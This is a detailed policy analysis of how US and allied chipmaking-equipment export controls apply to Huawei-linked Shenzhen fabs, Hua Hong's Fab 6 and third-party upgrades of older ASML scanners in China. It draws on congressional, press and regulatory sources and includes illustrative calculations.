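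The filings link the companies to the city rather than to Huawei, so evidence of a Huawei link has to come from other sources. According to the 2024 letter, former Huawei executives run SwaySure. The market research firm TrendForce describes SiCarrier as a spin-out from a Huawei laboratory. In May 2025 the Financial Times reported that Huawei was the key player behind three sites in Guanlan, a district of Shenzhen. OODA Loop's *Satellite images reveal Huawei’s advanced chip production line in China* lists the newspaper's sources as several people familiar with the matter, visits near the sites and satellite images. SwaySure and SiCarrier each run one of the sites, and Huawei runs the third, to make 7 nm phone and AI processors. Huawei denies links to the two start-ups, according to TecnoAndroid's *Huawei costruisce fabbriche segrete di chip per combattere le sanzioni statunitensi*, though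 industry experts say the company supports them with money, staff and technology.

SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, from September 2025, goes further, describing the fabs as "Huawei owned and operated". If "owned" means legal ownership, this conflicts with the filings for at least SwaySure. Legal ownership matters because the US rule on affiliates depends on who holds the shares.

| Company | Reported owner or link to Huawei | Reported neighbour | Added to the Entity List |
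|---|---|---|---|
| PXW (advanced logic) | Shenzhen city group | Pengjin | December 2022 |
| SwaySure (memory) | Shenzhen city group; former Huawei executives | Huawei's own plant in Guanlan | December 2024 |
| Pengxinxu, or PST | Shenzhen city group | SMIC, if it is the same company as Pensun | December 2024 |
| SiCarrier (chipmaking tools) | Shenzhen city group; Huawei spin-out | Huawei's own plant in Guanlan | December 2024 |
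| SiEn (Qingdao) | Talks with Huawei about an investment | None reported | December 2024 |
| Pengjin (gallium nitride chips) | Part of Huawei's network, according to SemiAnalysis | PXW, across the street | Not listed in October 2024 |

Patel and colleagues published satellite pictures of two of these neighbours in October 2024. One shows Pengjin building its cleanroom opposite PXW, and the other shows a new fab belonging to a company called Pensun beside one of SMIC's. Pensun is probably the English name of Pengxinxu, which would explain the abbreviation PST.

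### From an unlisted buyer to a restricted line

In the alleged scheme, an unlisted company orders equipment that it says is for mature or specialty chips, and the supplier ships it without a licence. Patel and colleagues write that the buyer can have the equipment delivered to a warehouse and "later moved into any fab, restricted or not". They say the rules make this easy, but give no example of a machine that was moved this way.

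Handing an American tool over to a listed company would be an in-country transfer that needs a licence, and a buyer that had planned the transfer from the start would also have lied to the supplier. BIS has long treated a customer's refusal of routine installation or maintenance as a red flag. A buyer that did not want the maker to see where a machine ended up would probably refuse these services.

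Gallium nitride chips go into chargers, power supplies and radio equipment, and making them does not normally require an immersion scanner, so a supplier should have been suspicious if Pengjin ordered one. An order for etching or cleaning machines would have looked much more ordinary, although some of those machines would be just as useful to PXW.

The network may not need to move any tools, however. The House Select Committee on the CCP states that PXW, SwaySure and Pengxinxu have used American, Dutch and Japanese equipment to build chips for Huawei. In that case the company that ordered the tools also uses them, and the problem is that it works for Huawei. The *BIS 50 Percent Affiliates Rule FAQ* from Kharon, a company that sells data on sanctions risk, quotes BIS guidance that dealing with a firm that acts as "an agent, a front, or a shell company" for a listed one would probably break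 US rules. Proving that a firm acts this way requires evidence about orders and instructions, which satellite pictures cannot provide.

Building next door is weak evidence that a company relocates tools. Fabs need very pure water, special gases, reliable power and experienced technicians, and they save money by sharing the suppliers that provide them. A city that finances several chip companies therefore has obvious reasons to put them in the same district. According to heise online's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer*, chipmakers and toolmakers often work together on production lines, although not usually as closely as in Guanlan. A company could also send a machine across the city by lorry, so being neighbours helps much less with passing on machines than with sharing wafers.

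### Why a scanner is harder to move than an etcher

An etcher is essentially a group of vacuum chambers around a robot that feeds them wafers. After moving one, technicians reconnect its gas, power and vacuum lines and run test wafers until the results match those from before the move. A large fab has many etchers, and its own engineers regularly do this kind of work.

A scanner is bigger and far more sensitive. McGuire told Congress that it has to move a wafer and a mask back and forth at high speed while keeping them aligned to within a few nanometres. It also needs a floor that barely vibrates, a very stable temperature and a connection to the machine that coats and develops the wafers. Moving the scanner disturbs all of this, so engineers have to realign and recalibrate it and match it to the other scanners on the new line. This can take weeks, and much of the expertise, software and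 spare parts come from ASML. McGuire thinks China probably could not keep its DUV scanners running without ASML's servicing.

ASML is well placed to notice a relocated scanner because it knows where it installed each one. Patel and colleagues write that advanced tools also send operating data to their makers' support staff, but that Chinese security law forbids US companies to share this data with foreign parties. If the same applies to ASML, its service staff in China could know things that its headquarters or the Dutch government does not.

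But a scanner in a restricted fab would not necessarily surprise ASML's engineers. Allied suppliers keep staff at advanced Chinese fabs, including SMIC's and Huawei's, and their governments largely allow it, according to McGuire. In 2023 and 2024 ASML also applied several times for US licences to send items to SwaySure, SiEn and its own repair subsidiaries in China. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that BIS had approved none of the applications it reviewed. To detect a relocation, an engineer would have to check the machine's serial number against the site where ASML first installed it.

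Relocation is therefore more plausible for etchers, deposition machines and cleaning tools than for scanners. A Huawei-linked company with an immersion scanner would usually benefit more from leaving it where ASML installed it and using it to make Huawei's chips or to process wafers sent from a neighbouring fab.

### The $7.3 billion estimate

Patel and colleagues estimated in October 2024 that the Huawei network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment that year, up from almost nothing in 2022. This would make it the world's fourth-largest buyer. If SMIC and the memory maker CXMT, which they describe as affiliated with Huawei, were included, the network would rank second, behind Taiwan's TSMC. They believed more than half of the equipment came from American companies.

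They do not explain in the text which companies they counted to reach the figure or how they divided sales among Chinese customers. They credit their chart of the largest buyers to company reports and SemiAnalysis. Toolmakers' public accounts usually give sales by country, so the division probably comes from SemiAnalysis's own research. Part of the figure was also a forecast, since two months of 2024 remained.

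The network's spending grew 27% in 2024, which implies about $5.7 billion in 2023 and $13 billion over the two years. Yet SemiAnalysis wrote in September 2025 that Huawei had bought "over $9B" of tools for its fabs and for reverse engineering. The later figure may cover fewer companies. The network was clearly a very large customer, but how much it spent is uncertain, and the figures don't include where the tools are now.

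### What the Select Committee found

The House Select Committee had better data, because the toolmakers gave it their sales figures. Over 11 months it collected information from Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron (TEL) in Japan. Together the five companies make 80–85% of the world's chipmaking equipment. The data cover their financial years 2022 to 2024 and part of 2025. The committee assumed the figures were accurate and let each company comment on the findings about it.

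In 2024, Chinese customers spent $38 billion on the five companies' products and services, up 66% from 2022. This was 39% of the companies' worldwide revenue. According to Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025), China's share of revenue reached 44% at TEL and 36% at both ASML and Applied Materials. State-owned companies accounted for 69% of the Chinese spending.

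Eight Chinese customers ranked among the top 30 in China for all five toolmakers. The committee flagged five of them as restricted: SMIC's Beijing operation, SwaySure, Pengxinxu, SiEn and the memory maker YMTC. It used "restricted" broadly, to include companies that the US listed only after the sales took place. It also included companies on two other US lists, one of military-linked companies and one limiting investment, neither of which by itself requires an export licence.

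The rules affected each toolmaker differently. In 2024 the three American companies together sold $786 million of equipment to companies that were already restricted at the time, while TEL sold them $1.23 billion and ASML $2.98 billion. PXW, on the Entity List since December 2022, was a top customer only of ASML and TEL. Some of those sales may predate the listing, but the House Select Committee on the CCP notes that most Dutch and Japanese exports did not need US approval even after it. PXW therefore had much less reason to use a friendly buyer for a Dutch scanner than for an American etcher.

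Some restricted companies could also get American tools with BIS's permission. One toolmaker submitted 196 licence applications between 2021 and 2024 to supply SMIC or its restricted affiliates. BIS approved 110 and denied 22, and the rest were pending or returned without a decision. The committee thinks the approved equipment was very probably not the most advanced kind.

The committee's nearest thing to evidence of substitute buyers is Lam Research's sales data. From 2023 to 2024, Lam's sales to companies already under restrictions fell by about $900 million, while its sales to all companies that were restricted by February 2025 rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion. By subtraction, sales to the companies in that group that were not yet restricted grew from roughly $0.4 billion to $3.3 billion. The committee suggests that Lam "may have shifted" its business to companies that had replaced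 the restricted ones.

This pattern fits a Huawei network, but the group is too mixed to prove there was one. The group probably includes CXMT, which the US Defense Department put on its list of military companies in January 2025. CXMT was an established memory maker expanding its own production, so sales to it would not show that anyone had set up a substitute. Some toolmakers also told the committee that they had shipped delayed Chinese orders from 2021 and 2022 to fill the gap left when customers elsewhere cut their spending in 2023.

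The report says that Chinese companies "can" divert equipment to another fab and "could be" diverting the NXT:1980i scanners they bought for mature production, but it does not document any tool being moved. The committee is suspicious because Chinese orders for that model nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. It says that it did not look for illegal activity and does not claim that any toolmaker broke the law. The five toolmakers each told the committee that they complied with export controls or had adequate procedures for doing so. ARY News' *US lawmakers call for broader ban on chipmaking tool sales to China* accordingly reported that the $38 billion in purchases broke no law.

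A search for relocated tools would need the toolmakers' installation and service records, which would show where each machine was first set up and where engineers last repaired it. The committee instead published revenues, unit sales and licence applications, which show who paid for equipment.

The report makes nine recommendations. The broadest is to control far more equipment across the whole of China, whoever the buyer is. Others would bring Dutch and Japanese rules into line with American ones, restrict components for Chinese toolmakers, give BIS more staff and pay whistleblowers. The recommendation on diversion has five parts:

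- Apply a listed fab's restrictions automatically to all its subsidiaries and affiliates.
- Let toolmakers sell only to the final user, and require them to inspect fabs regularly.
- Make exporters notify BIS of the equipment they ship.
- Put location tracking in suitable tools, so that makers can check where they are and report suspected violations.
- Punish suppliers that ignore signs of diversion through middlemen in other countries.

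Inspections and tracking would address relocation most directly. Tracking would show that a scanner had moved across Shenzhen, but not that a scanner still in its original fab was making chips for Huawei.

### The listings of December 2024

BIS acted quickly against PXW but more slowly against the rest of the network. Bloomberg reported in October 2022 that PXW might help Huawei get around sanctions, and BIS listed the company that December, citing a "risk of diversion" to a company already on the list. Bloomberg described a wider group of Huawei-linked fabs in August 2023, but SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn were still unlisted when the Select Committee's leaders wrote to the commerce secretary in October 2024.

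BIS listed all three on 2 December 2024. They were among 140 additions in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, according to *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (Friedman, O'Casey and Xing, 2024). BIS said it would normally refuse licences for SiEn, but SwaySure and Pengxinxu received exceptions for some types of US technology. Moolenaar also objected to these exceptions in his letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP.

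The listings did not require ASML or TEL to stop selling. Early figures for 2025 suggest that both companies' sales to restricted customers fell below their 2024 level anyway, but stayed above their 2022 level. The House Select Committee on the CCP could not tell whether the drop was lasting or reflected delayed orders.

In November 2025, McGuire named three Huawei-linked companies that BIS had not listed: Jing Peng Hi-Tech, Dongguan Guangmao and Wuhan CXT. He said that such fabs were often across the street from PXW or SwaySure. Jing Peng may be another spelling of Pengjin, the company that SemiAnalysis had pointed out opposite PXW. If so, it was still unlisted a year later. Patel and colleagues had proposed updating the list every month and checking the areas around listed fabs, because China can set up new companies faster than BIS can list them.

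### What a 50% ownership test would catch

BIS tried to solve this problem with the affiliates rule, issued on 29 September 2025. The rule extends a listed company's restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties own 50% or more, directly or through other companies. Exporters would have to check a customer's ownership as well as its name.

The affiliates rule was in force for about six weeks. Under a trade truce reached on 30 October 2025, the United States suspended it in return for a pause in China's restrictions on rare-earth exports, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) put the suspension into effect, and a further BIS rule extended it through 10 January 2027, as reported in Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of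 Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). In early December 2026 the rule was therefore still suspended but not repealed. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* predicts that its return in January will depend as much on trade diplomacy as on compliance policy.

Someone could set up a new fab in Shenzhen while the rule is in force. PXW and SwaySure are on the Entity List, but the city group that owns them is not.

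| Owners of the new fab | Does the rule cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| PXW 60%, private investors 40% | Yes | One listed company owns at least half |
| PXW 30%, SwaySure 20%, private investors 50% | Yes | The listed companies' stakes add up to 50% |
| PXW 30%, SwaySure 19%, private investors 51% | No | The listed stakes add up to 49% |
| City group 100% | No | The owner is not listed |
| Private investors 100%, with Huawei choosing the managers | No | The test measures ownership, not control |

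In the second case, the fab would face the stricter of PXW's and SwaySure's licensing terms. If the fab owned half of another company, the rule would cover that company too. In the third case, the supplier would have to investigate the minority stakes as a red flag, but the restrictions would not apply automatically.

The fourth case is close to what happened in Shenzhen. Only one of the city group's four companies, PXW, was on the Entity List in 2023. A 50% test would not have covered SwaySure, Pengxinxu or SiCarrier, because PXW did not own them. Kharon explains that the restrictions extend from a listed company to its subsidiaries but not to its parent, so they cannot extend through the parent to a sister company.

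BIS could restrict the sister companies by listing the city group. This would also restrict every other foreign company that the group at least half owns, including any with no connection to chips. The owners could respond by selling enough shares to bring their stakes below half. The House Select Committee on the CCP reports that Shenzhen's state asset agency holds a stake "potentially just short of 50%" in Honor, the phone maker that Huawei sold in 2020 to free it from US restrictions. The committee wants the rule to cover any affiliate of a listed fab, whatever the size of the stake, but warns that Chinese companies "do not need official corporate links" to help each other evade controls.

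## Hua Hong and the fab that changes what it makes

A chipmaker that can buy foreign tools in its own name can equip a fab for ordinary chips and later develop an advanced process in the same building, without needing another company to buy the tools or a bridge to carry wafers between fabs. Hua Hong Group, China's second-largest chipmaker, reportedly began doing this in 2025 at Fab 6 in Shanghai. In April 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered American toolmakers by letter to halt certain shipments to the plant.

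### What is known about Fab 6

Reuters' *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive* (2026) made the case public on 16 March 2026. Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Huali Microelectronics, the group's contract chipmaking business, was preparing a 7 nm process. SMIC was then the only Chinese company making such chips. Another source said development at Fab 6 had begun in 2025 with support from Chinese toolmakers, including the Huawei spin-out SiCarrier. Three of the sources said Huawei was also working with Hua Hong on the process.

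Huali aimed for an initial capacity of a few thousand 7 nm wafers a month by the end of 2026, and more later. One source said that Biren, a Chinese AI processor designer on the Entity List since 2023, was already using the line for tape-out, the step that turns a finished design into a physical prototype. This suggests that the process had moved beyond early research, although a prototype can come long before reliable mass production. In April, Freifeld, also writing for Reuters, reported that Huawei planned to move part of its AI chip production from SMIC to Hua Hong.

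Almost everything known about the case comes from Reuters and its unnamed sources. TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Moves to Block Chip Tool Shipments to China* (2026) and a policy brief by FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, both rely on Reuters' account of the letters. The letters provide some corroboration, because US officials have their own intelligence and took the risk seriously enough to act.

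No public report up to early December 2026 appears to confirm that Fab 6 has reached its target, or that it sells 7 nm chips at all. Hua Hong's listed company describes a very different business. Presenting the third-quarter results, its chairman, Peng Bai, called it a "specialty technology foundry" and spoke of demand for microcontrollers, flash memory and power chips, according to *Hua Hong Q3 profit jumps 147pc on AI-driven demand* (Feng, 2026). The company changed its name from Hua Hong Semiconductor to Hua Hong Grace Semiconductor in June, according to a Hong Kong stock exchange notice, *Change of Company Name* (HKEX, 2026). *Hua Hong Grace completes Huali Micoelectronics acquisition, state parent raises stake* (Chen, 2026) reports that in September the company completed the share issue for its purchase of 97.4988% of Huali.

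Peng's description is only weak evidence against the Reuters account. Huali has run its two fabs through separate companies, so the purchase may not include Fab 6. A chipmaker facing US restrictions also has little reason to advertise an advanced line.

### Why a 28 nm fab already has the scanners

Fab 6 makes 28 and 22 nm chips, according to the company's website. The tightest wiring on a typical 28 nm chip repeats about every 90 nm. This is just too fine for a scanner that doesn't use water, whose limit is 96 nm, but an immersion scanner can print it in one exposure. A 28 nm fab therefore normally owns the type of scanner that a 7 nm process needs, and can use it for multipatterning.

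Huali's initial target would take up surprisingly little scanner time. The SMIC example assumed that one immersion scanner makes 135,000 exposures a month and that an advanced wafer needs 40 of them. If "a few thousand" means 4,000 wafers:

4,000 × 40 = 160,000 exposures a month, or the full output of about 1.2 scanners

Huali could probably find this capacity among its existing machines by giving up some of its ordinary business. If a 28 nm wafer needs ten immersion exposures (another assumption), the same scanner time would have been enough for 16,000 such wafers, so each 7 nm wafer would displace four 28 nm wafers. An unexplained fall in Fab 6's output of mature chips would be a useful sign that the fab had changed what it makes, though weak demand could also cause one.

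Making 7 nm chips also takes more than scanners. The transistors on a 28 nm chip are flat, while those on a 7 nm chip stand up from the silicon as thin fins, which require more precise etching and deposition. Multipatterning adds further etching and deposition steps, and the fab has to find smaller defects. Fab 6 would probably have to buy new machines for this work, so even a fab that changes its product in place still depends on suppliers for a while. Lam Research and Applied Materials sell etching and deposition machines, and KLA sells inspection and measuring equipment. SiCarrier's involvement suggests that Huali was looking for Chinese alternatives.

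Reuters could not determine how Hua Hong had developed the process or which major equipment suppliers were involved, and ASML told the agency that it does not comment on deliveries. It is therefore an inference that Huali is using imported mature-node tools for 7 nm work. The inference is strong for scanners, since Fab 6 must have had immersion machines for its 28 nm production and few companies other than ASML sold them. It is weaker for the other equipment, some of which may be Chinese.

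### What an is-informed letter does

The Commerce Department sent its letters in the week before 28 April 2026, according to two people who spoke to Freifeld. At least a handful of companies received one, and the sources believed that Lam, Applied Materials and KLA were among them. The letters restricted tools and other materials for Fab 6 and Fab 8a, two sites where US officials thought Hua Hong might make China's most sophisticated chips. Fab 8a does not appear on Huali's website, and sources believe it is still under construction. The sources said the letters were also meant to prevent shipments to Huali itself.

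The legal basis is most likely section 744.23, the end-use control on advanced-chip fabs, though the department has not published the letters. Under that section, BIS can tell an individual company that a specific export or in-country transfer needs a licence because there is an "unacceptable risk" that the item will be used in an activity the control covers. A senior BIS official must authorise the notice. BIS can give it orally, but must follow up in writing within two working days.

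Such a letter requires the recipient to get a licence before shipping. In practice this is close to a ban, because BIS by default refuses licences under this control for buyers headquartered in China. BIS needs to find only an unacceptable risk to issue a letter, so the letters do not prove that Fab 6 has produced a 7 nm chip or that Hua Hong has broken any rule.

The letter also means that suppliers no longer have to judge for themselves whether they need a licence. Once a company has a letter naming Fab 6, it needs a licence for the listed items even if it believes the fab makes only 28 nm chips. A letter is especially useful for Fab 8a, because suppliers cannot judge an unfinished fab by its products.

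| | Is-informed letter | Entity List addition | New regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | The companies that receive it | Anyone supplying items under US jurisdiction to the listed organisation | Anyone whose exports fit its terms |
| When it takes effect | On notice to the company | Usually on publication, after several agencies have agreed | On the date set in the rule |
| Public text | No | Yes | Yes |

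A letter is faster mainly because BIS can skip the drafting and review that come before a rule. Once a rule is ready, it can take effect almost as quickly. BIS issued a rule tightening its AI chip controls on 16 November 2026 that took effect on 19 November, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* (2026). Entity List additions vary more in timing. PXW's came about two months after the first press reports, and SwaySure's about 16 months after.

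Even the letters came about five weeks after the Reuters report and at least several months after the work at Fab 6 began. Huali could have taken delivery of new equipment in the meantime, but how much it received is not public.

### The cost of secrecy

Because a letter binds only its recipients, BIS has to think of every company that might supply the fab. A smaller American toolmaker without a letter might not know that BIS considers Fab 6 a risk. The general end-use control still applies to that toolmaker, but the company could argue that it relied on Huali's public description of the fab. An Entity List addition would have put every supplier on notice at once.

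The letters may also leave out overseas subsidiaries. McGuire told Freifeld that they were "an overdue and welcome first step" but would have an effect only if they covered all shipments by US toolmakers, including those from subsidiaries abroad. American companies make some of their equipment in Asia. Whether a letter to the parent company stops a machine built there depends on the letter's wording, which outsiders cannot check, and on whether the machine is subject to US rules.

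Outsiders also can't easily tell whether the restrictions are still in force. In 2022 the department sent similar letters to Lam, Applied Materials and KLA about advanced Chinese fabs, and to Nvidia and AMD about AI chips. It later turned those letters into rules that applied to more companies. Freifeld writes that letters have been fairly common under the Trump administration but have not always led to regulations. If BIS withdrew the Hua Hong letters as part of a trade deal, for example, the public might not find out.

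Secrecy has one advantage for BIS. Fabs can stockpile when it proposes a rule, but they get no warning of a letter until the first supplier cancels a delivery. Investors learned of the letters after the recipients did. On the day Reuters published its report, shares in Lam fell 3.1%, KLA 4.7% and Applied Materials 5.8%.

One of Freifeld's sources thought suppliers could lose billions of dollars in sales, especially those equipping a new fab or one that was retooling for more advanced chips. China accounted for about 35% of Lam's recent quarterly revenue and 30% of Applied Materials', according to TrendForce. KLA made 24.3% of its revenue, or $830 million, in China in the first three months of 2026. These figures cover all Chinese customers, not just Hua Hong.

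The Commerce Department declined to comment on the letters, and Hua Hong and the three toolmakers did not immediately respond to Freifeld. In March, Hua Hong Group, Huali, Huawei, SiCarrier and Biren had not responded to Reuters' questions about the 7 nm process.

### Dutch and Japanese suppliers

The letters do not appear to have bound ASML or Tokyo Electron. All the reported recipients are American, and Freifeld notes that Hua Hong might be able to replace the blocked tools with foreign or Chinese ones. BIS could also send foreign companies letters, but only for items subject to US rules. Such a letter could cover, for example, an American-made spare part that ASML shipped to Shanghai, but could not easily cover a complete scanner sent from Veldhoven, because of the exemption for allied countries.

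The Dutch government could still refuse to license a new immersion scanner for Fab 6, at least for the NXT:1970i and later models. But it would have to make that decision itself, and there is no public sign of whether it has. Even if Huali got the scanner, losing American etching machines could slow it down, since it would need to find replacements and adapt its process to them. Tokyo Electron sells both etching and deposition machines, so the letters could move some of the business to Japan. The MATCH Act, which would name Hua Hong as a restricted entity, would press allies to close this gap.

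### What a supplier could have known

If an American company lawfully sold Fab 6 an etching machine for its 28 nm line in 2021, before the end-use control existed, Huali's later change of plan does not make that sale illegal. The seller also has no general duty to retrieve the machine.

A sale in 2025 is harder to judge. The website still described a 28/22 nm fab, but the supplier may have had better information. Huali might have ordered a machine designed for finer features than a 28 nm chip has, or the supplier's engineers might have seen SiCarrier's staff at work on an unfamiliar line. Under US rules, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that something is true, so a supplier can have knowledge of a change at the fab even if the customer never admits it.

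It is also unclear when Fab 6 legally became an advanced facility. The end-use control depends on whether advanced "production" takes place there, and research alone may not count. But a tape-out for Biren seems much closer than a laboratory experiment to the late-stage engineering that BIS says can count, so Fab 6 may have qualified well before it could make chips in volume.

After 16 March 2026, a supplier could hardly have kept relying on the website. A news report based on unnamed sources is a good reason to ask whether the fab makes 7 nm chips, even though it does not prove that it does. If the supplier still could not tell what level of chip Fab 6 made, it already needed a licence to sell chipmaking equipment there. The April letter may therefore have changed little for a careful company, but it mattered more for one that had accepted Huali's assurances.

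### Servicing the machines already there

The same control also covers spare parts, software updates and controlled technical advice that are subject to US rules, so it can make keeping an old machine running unlawful. Once a supplier knows that advanced production takes place in Fab 6, it needs a licence to provide any of these, even for a machine that serves only the 28 nm line.

A repair can be unlawful even if it involves no new part or software. General Prohibition Ten of the US regulations forbids a company to service an item subject to those regulations if it knows that a violation has occurred in connection with the item. If Huali switched the 2021 etching machine to 7 nm production without a licence it needed, the change was probably an unlawful in-country transfer. A supplier that knew this could not lawfully repair the machine, although its own sale had been legal. If the machine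 still processed only 28 nm wafers, there might have been no such violation, and the repair might be lawful as long as the engineer supplied nothing that needed a licence. The supplier would need to see what the machine had been processing to know which case applied.

Refusing to service Huali's machines could hurt the company, but probably not at once. Inspection and measuring machines need regular calibration, and a new process needs many adjustments before it yields enough working chips. KLA earned 23% of its revenue from services in early 2026, and it warns investors that BIS rules can limit the products and services it provides to certain Chinese customers. A fab with spare parts in stock and experienced engineers could keep many machines running for some time.

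ASML's engineers, including Americans, could probably go on maintaining Fab 6's scanners, provided they used no parts, software or technology for which the company needed a US or Dutch licence. The US rule against servicing foreign-made tools at advanced fabs applies to US persons, but BIS has exempted those who work for companies based in allied countries.

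## Older ASML scanners improved with parts from other suppliers

ASML can still maintain many of its scanners in China, but export rules largely prevent it from upgrading them. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese fabs were upgrading the machines without ASML's help, using parts bought from other suppliers. Controls on who buys a scanner and where it is installed do little to prevent this, because a fab can upgrade a scanner without selling or moving it.

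### What the Financial Times reported

Eleanor Olcott's article of 19 December 2025 cites people familiar with the matter on upgrades at fabs that make advanced phone and AI chips. According to its opening paragraphs, reproduced in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*, these fabs obtained better wafer stages, lenses and sensors on the secondary market, where companies trade used and surplus equipment. Many of the fabs rely on the NXT:1980i for 7 nm production.

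Fudzilla's *China upgrades ASML kit to get around US controls* (2025) summarises the rest of the investigation. Several sources told the newspaper that the fabs had bought parts abroad and shipped them to China, where third-party engineers installed them. They also said the upgrades had raised AI chip output. SMIC and Huawei both run 7 nm lines on older ASML machines, but it was unclear whether both had obtained the full set of parts.

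ASML replied that it complies with the law and "does not support system upgrades" that raise performance beyond what the law allows. It did not say whether the upgrades had happened.

Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines* adds that the work had been going on for about a year and that some of the engineers were former lithography specialists. The article draws on the same investigation, so it is not independent confirmation. The evidence comes from several anonymous sources who spoke to one newspaper. The sources agree on the types of parts, but the published accounts do not include the number of machines upgraded or any overlay measurements from before and after the work.

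Many scanners in China could be candidates for such upgrades. The Centre for Technology & Statecraft, a Washington group, estimates that Chinese chipmakers imported 343 immersion scanners from ASML between 2012 and early 2026, including 270 NXT:1980i models. The Tom's Hardware article *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* finds the total plausible but questions some of the group's other estimates.

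### The limits on ASML's own work

The Financial Times reports that ASML is allowed to provide engineering support for existing machines in China but not to improve their overlay or raise their throughput by more than 1%. Dutch regulations support the throughput limit more clearly than the overlay limit.

The throughput limit matches the Dutch entry on add-ons that speed up a controlled scanner by at least 1%. The entry appears in Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025), an amendment that took effect on 1 April 2025. The entry requires a licence, so it amounts to a ban only if the Dutch government refuses the applications. Licences granted before April 2025 remained valid until they expired, so if ASML already held one for a throughput upgrade, it could have kept supplying that upgrade until then.

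The Dutch list has no matching entry for overlay, but the November 2025 version in the Staatscourant covers specially designed parts for scanners in the middle band, and the software and technology needed to use them. ASML therefore needs a licence to send a better wafer stage for an NXT:1980i from the Netherlands to China. The Dutch government could refuse the licence, or allow repairs on condition that they do not improve overlay. Such a condition would explain the limit the newspaper reported, but ASML's licences are not public. The ban on overlay improvements therefore rests on the newspaper's account, unlike the 1% throughput threshold, which is documented.

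These limits could become stricter. The newspaper's sources said BIS had been examining ASML's support for Chinese customers and preparing rules against some of the servicing that BIS still allows. The trade truce made it uncertain whether BIS would issue those rules.

### What a stage, a lens and a sensor do

The wafer stage is the platform that carries the wafer beneath the lens. It has to speed up, move steadily during an exposure, then stop and reverse, many times for each wafer. A small error in its position misplaces the pattern. Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?* describes a stage in an EUV machine that positions the wafer to within a nanometre and corrects itself 20,000 times a second. Immersion stages do the same job but must also cope with the water between lens and wafer. A better stage can improve overlay by vibrating less and keeping a steadier temperature, and can raise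 throughput by moving faster without losing accuracy.

Every projection lens distorts the image a little, shifting some parts of the pattern more than others. Much of this distortion cancels out when the same scanner prints two layers that must line up. A better lens therefore helps most when a fab prints such layers on different machines. It would not print finer lines unless it also had a higher numerical aperture.

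The word "lenses" in the published accounts could mean complete projection lenses or smaller optical parts, such as those inside sensors. The difference matters because a projection lens is among the hardest parts of a scanner to make and replace.

Alignment sensors detect marks that earlier steps left on the wafer. Wafers stretch and warp as the fab heats them and adds or removes material, so the earlier pattern is rarely exactly where the design puts it. The scanner uses the sensor readings to shift and reshape the next exposure to match that pattern. Better sensors can measure faint or damaged marks more accurately. Measuring more marks also helps but takes time. ASML's machines have two stages, so they can measure one wafer while exposing another. The extra measurements therefore slow production only if measuring a wafer takes longer than exposing it.

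Software or better measurement could improve a fab's overlay without any change to its scanners' stages or lenses. For example, ASML's Japanese competitor Nikon sells a function that detects irregular errors across a wafer and corrects them so that layers from different scanners match better, according to Nikon Precision's *options and upgrades*.

### How much better overlay is worth

The scanner is only one source of misalignment. The other steps also contribute, for example when heating distorts the wafer. If the two kinds of error are independent, they combine as follows:

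total error = √(scanner error² + process error²)

With a scanner error of 2.5 nm and a process error of 2.0 nm, the total is:

√(2.5² + 2.0²) ≈ 3.2 nm

If new parts reduce the scanner error to 1.6 nm, the total becomes:

√(1.6² + 2.0²) ≈ 2.6 nm

The scanner error has fallen by 36%, but the total error by only 20%. Even a perfect scanner would leave the 2.0 nm that comes from the rest of the process. The figures are illustrative, although 2.5 nm is also the NXT:1980i's quoted machine-matched overlay.

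A 20% improvement can have a large or small effect on yield, the share of chips that work, depending on how much misalignment the chip can tolerate. The table assumes that a chip needs 30 critical alignments and fails if the error in any one of them exceeds the limit. It also assumes that the errors are independent and normally distributed, and that each total given above equals three standard deviations. It ignores all other defects.

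| Largest error the chip tolerates | Chips that pass at 3.2 nm total error | Chips that pass at 2.6 nm total error |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 nm | 56% | 90% |
| 3.0 nm | 86% | 99% |
| 4.0 nm | 99% | Almost 100% |

In the first row, the fab gets about 60% more working chips from the same number of wafers. In the last row, it gains almost nothing because the old scanner was already good enough. Fabs that use multipatterning are more likely to be near the top of the table because their exposures have to line up closely.

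Better overlay might lead to smaller chips rather than a higher yield. Chris Mack, a lithography specialist interviewed in Tom's Hardware's *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing*, explained that overlay errors accumulate as a fab adds exposures. Designers can allow for these errors by leaving more space around features, but this makes the chips bigger, so fewer fit on each wafer. With better overlay, designers could reduce that space.

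Poor overlay can also reduce throughput. Fabs measure the alignment of a printed pattern before etching it into the wafer. If the error is too large, they can strip off the light-sensitive film and print the layer again, which takes more scanner time. ChinaTalk gives the example of a fab that has to repeat 30% of its exposures and so needs 30% more scanners.

On the earlier assumptions, one scanner makes 135,000 exposures a month and an advanced wafer needs 40. If repeats add 10% to the necessary exposures, about 122,700 are useful. If better overlay cuts the repeats to 5%, about 128,600 are useful, enough for nearly 150 more wafers a month. Speeding up the scanner by 1% would add only about 31 wafers. A rule that limits speed but not overlay could therefore leave the more valuable improvement unrestricted.

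### When a repair becomes an upgrade

For example, a scanner might have an overlay error of 2.5 nm when new and 3.0 nm after years of wear. If the fab replaces its stage and the error falls to 2.3 nm, 0.5 nm of the gain restores the original performance and 0.2 nm is new. An inspector who knows only the figures from just before and after the replacement would count all 0.7 nm as an upgrade. Comparing the result with the brochure could also mislead the inspector, because a maker usually guarantees a maximum error and an individual machine can do better from the start.

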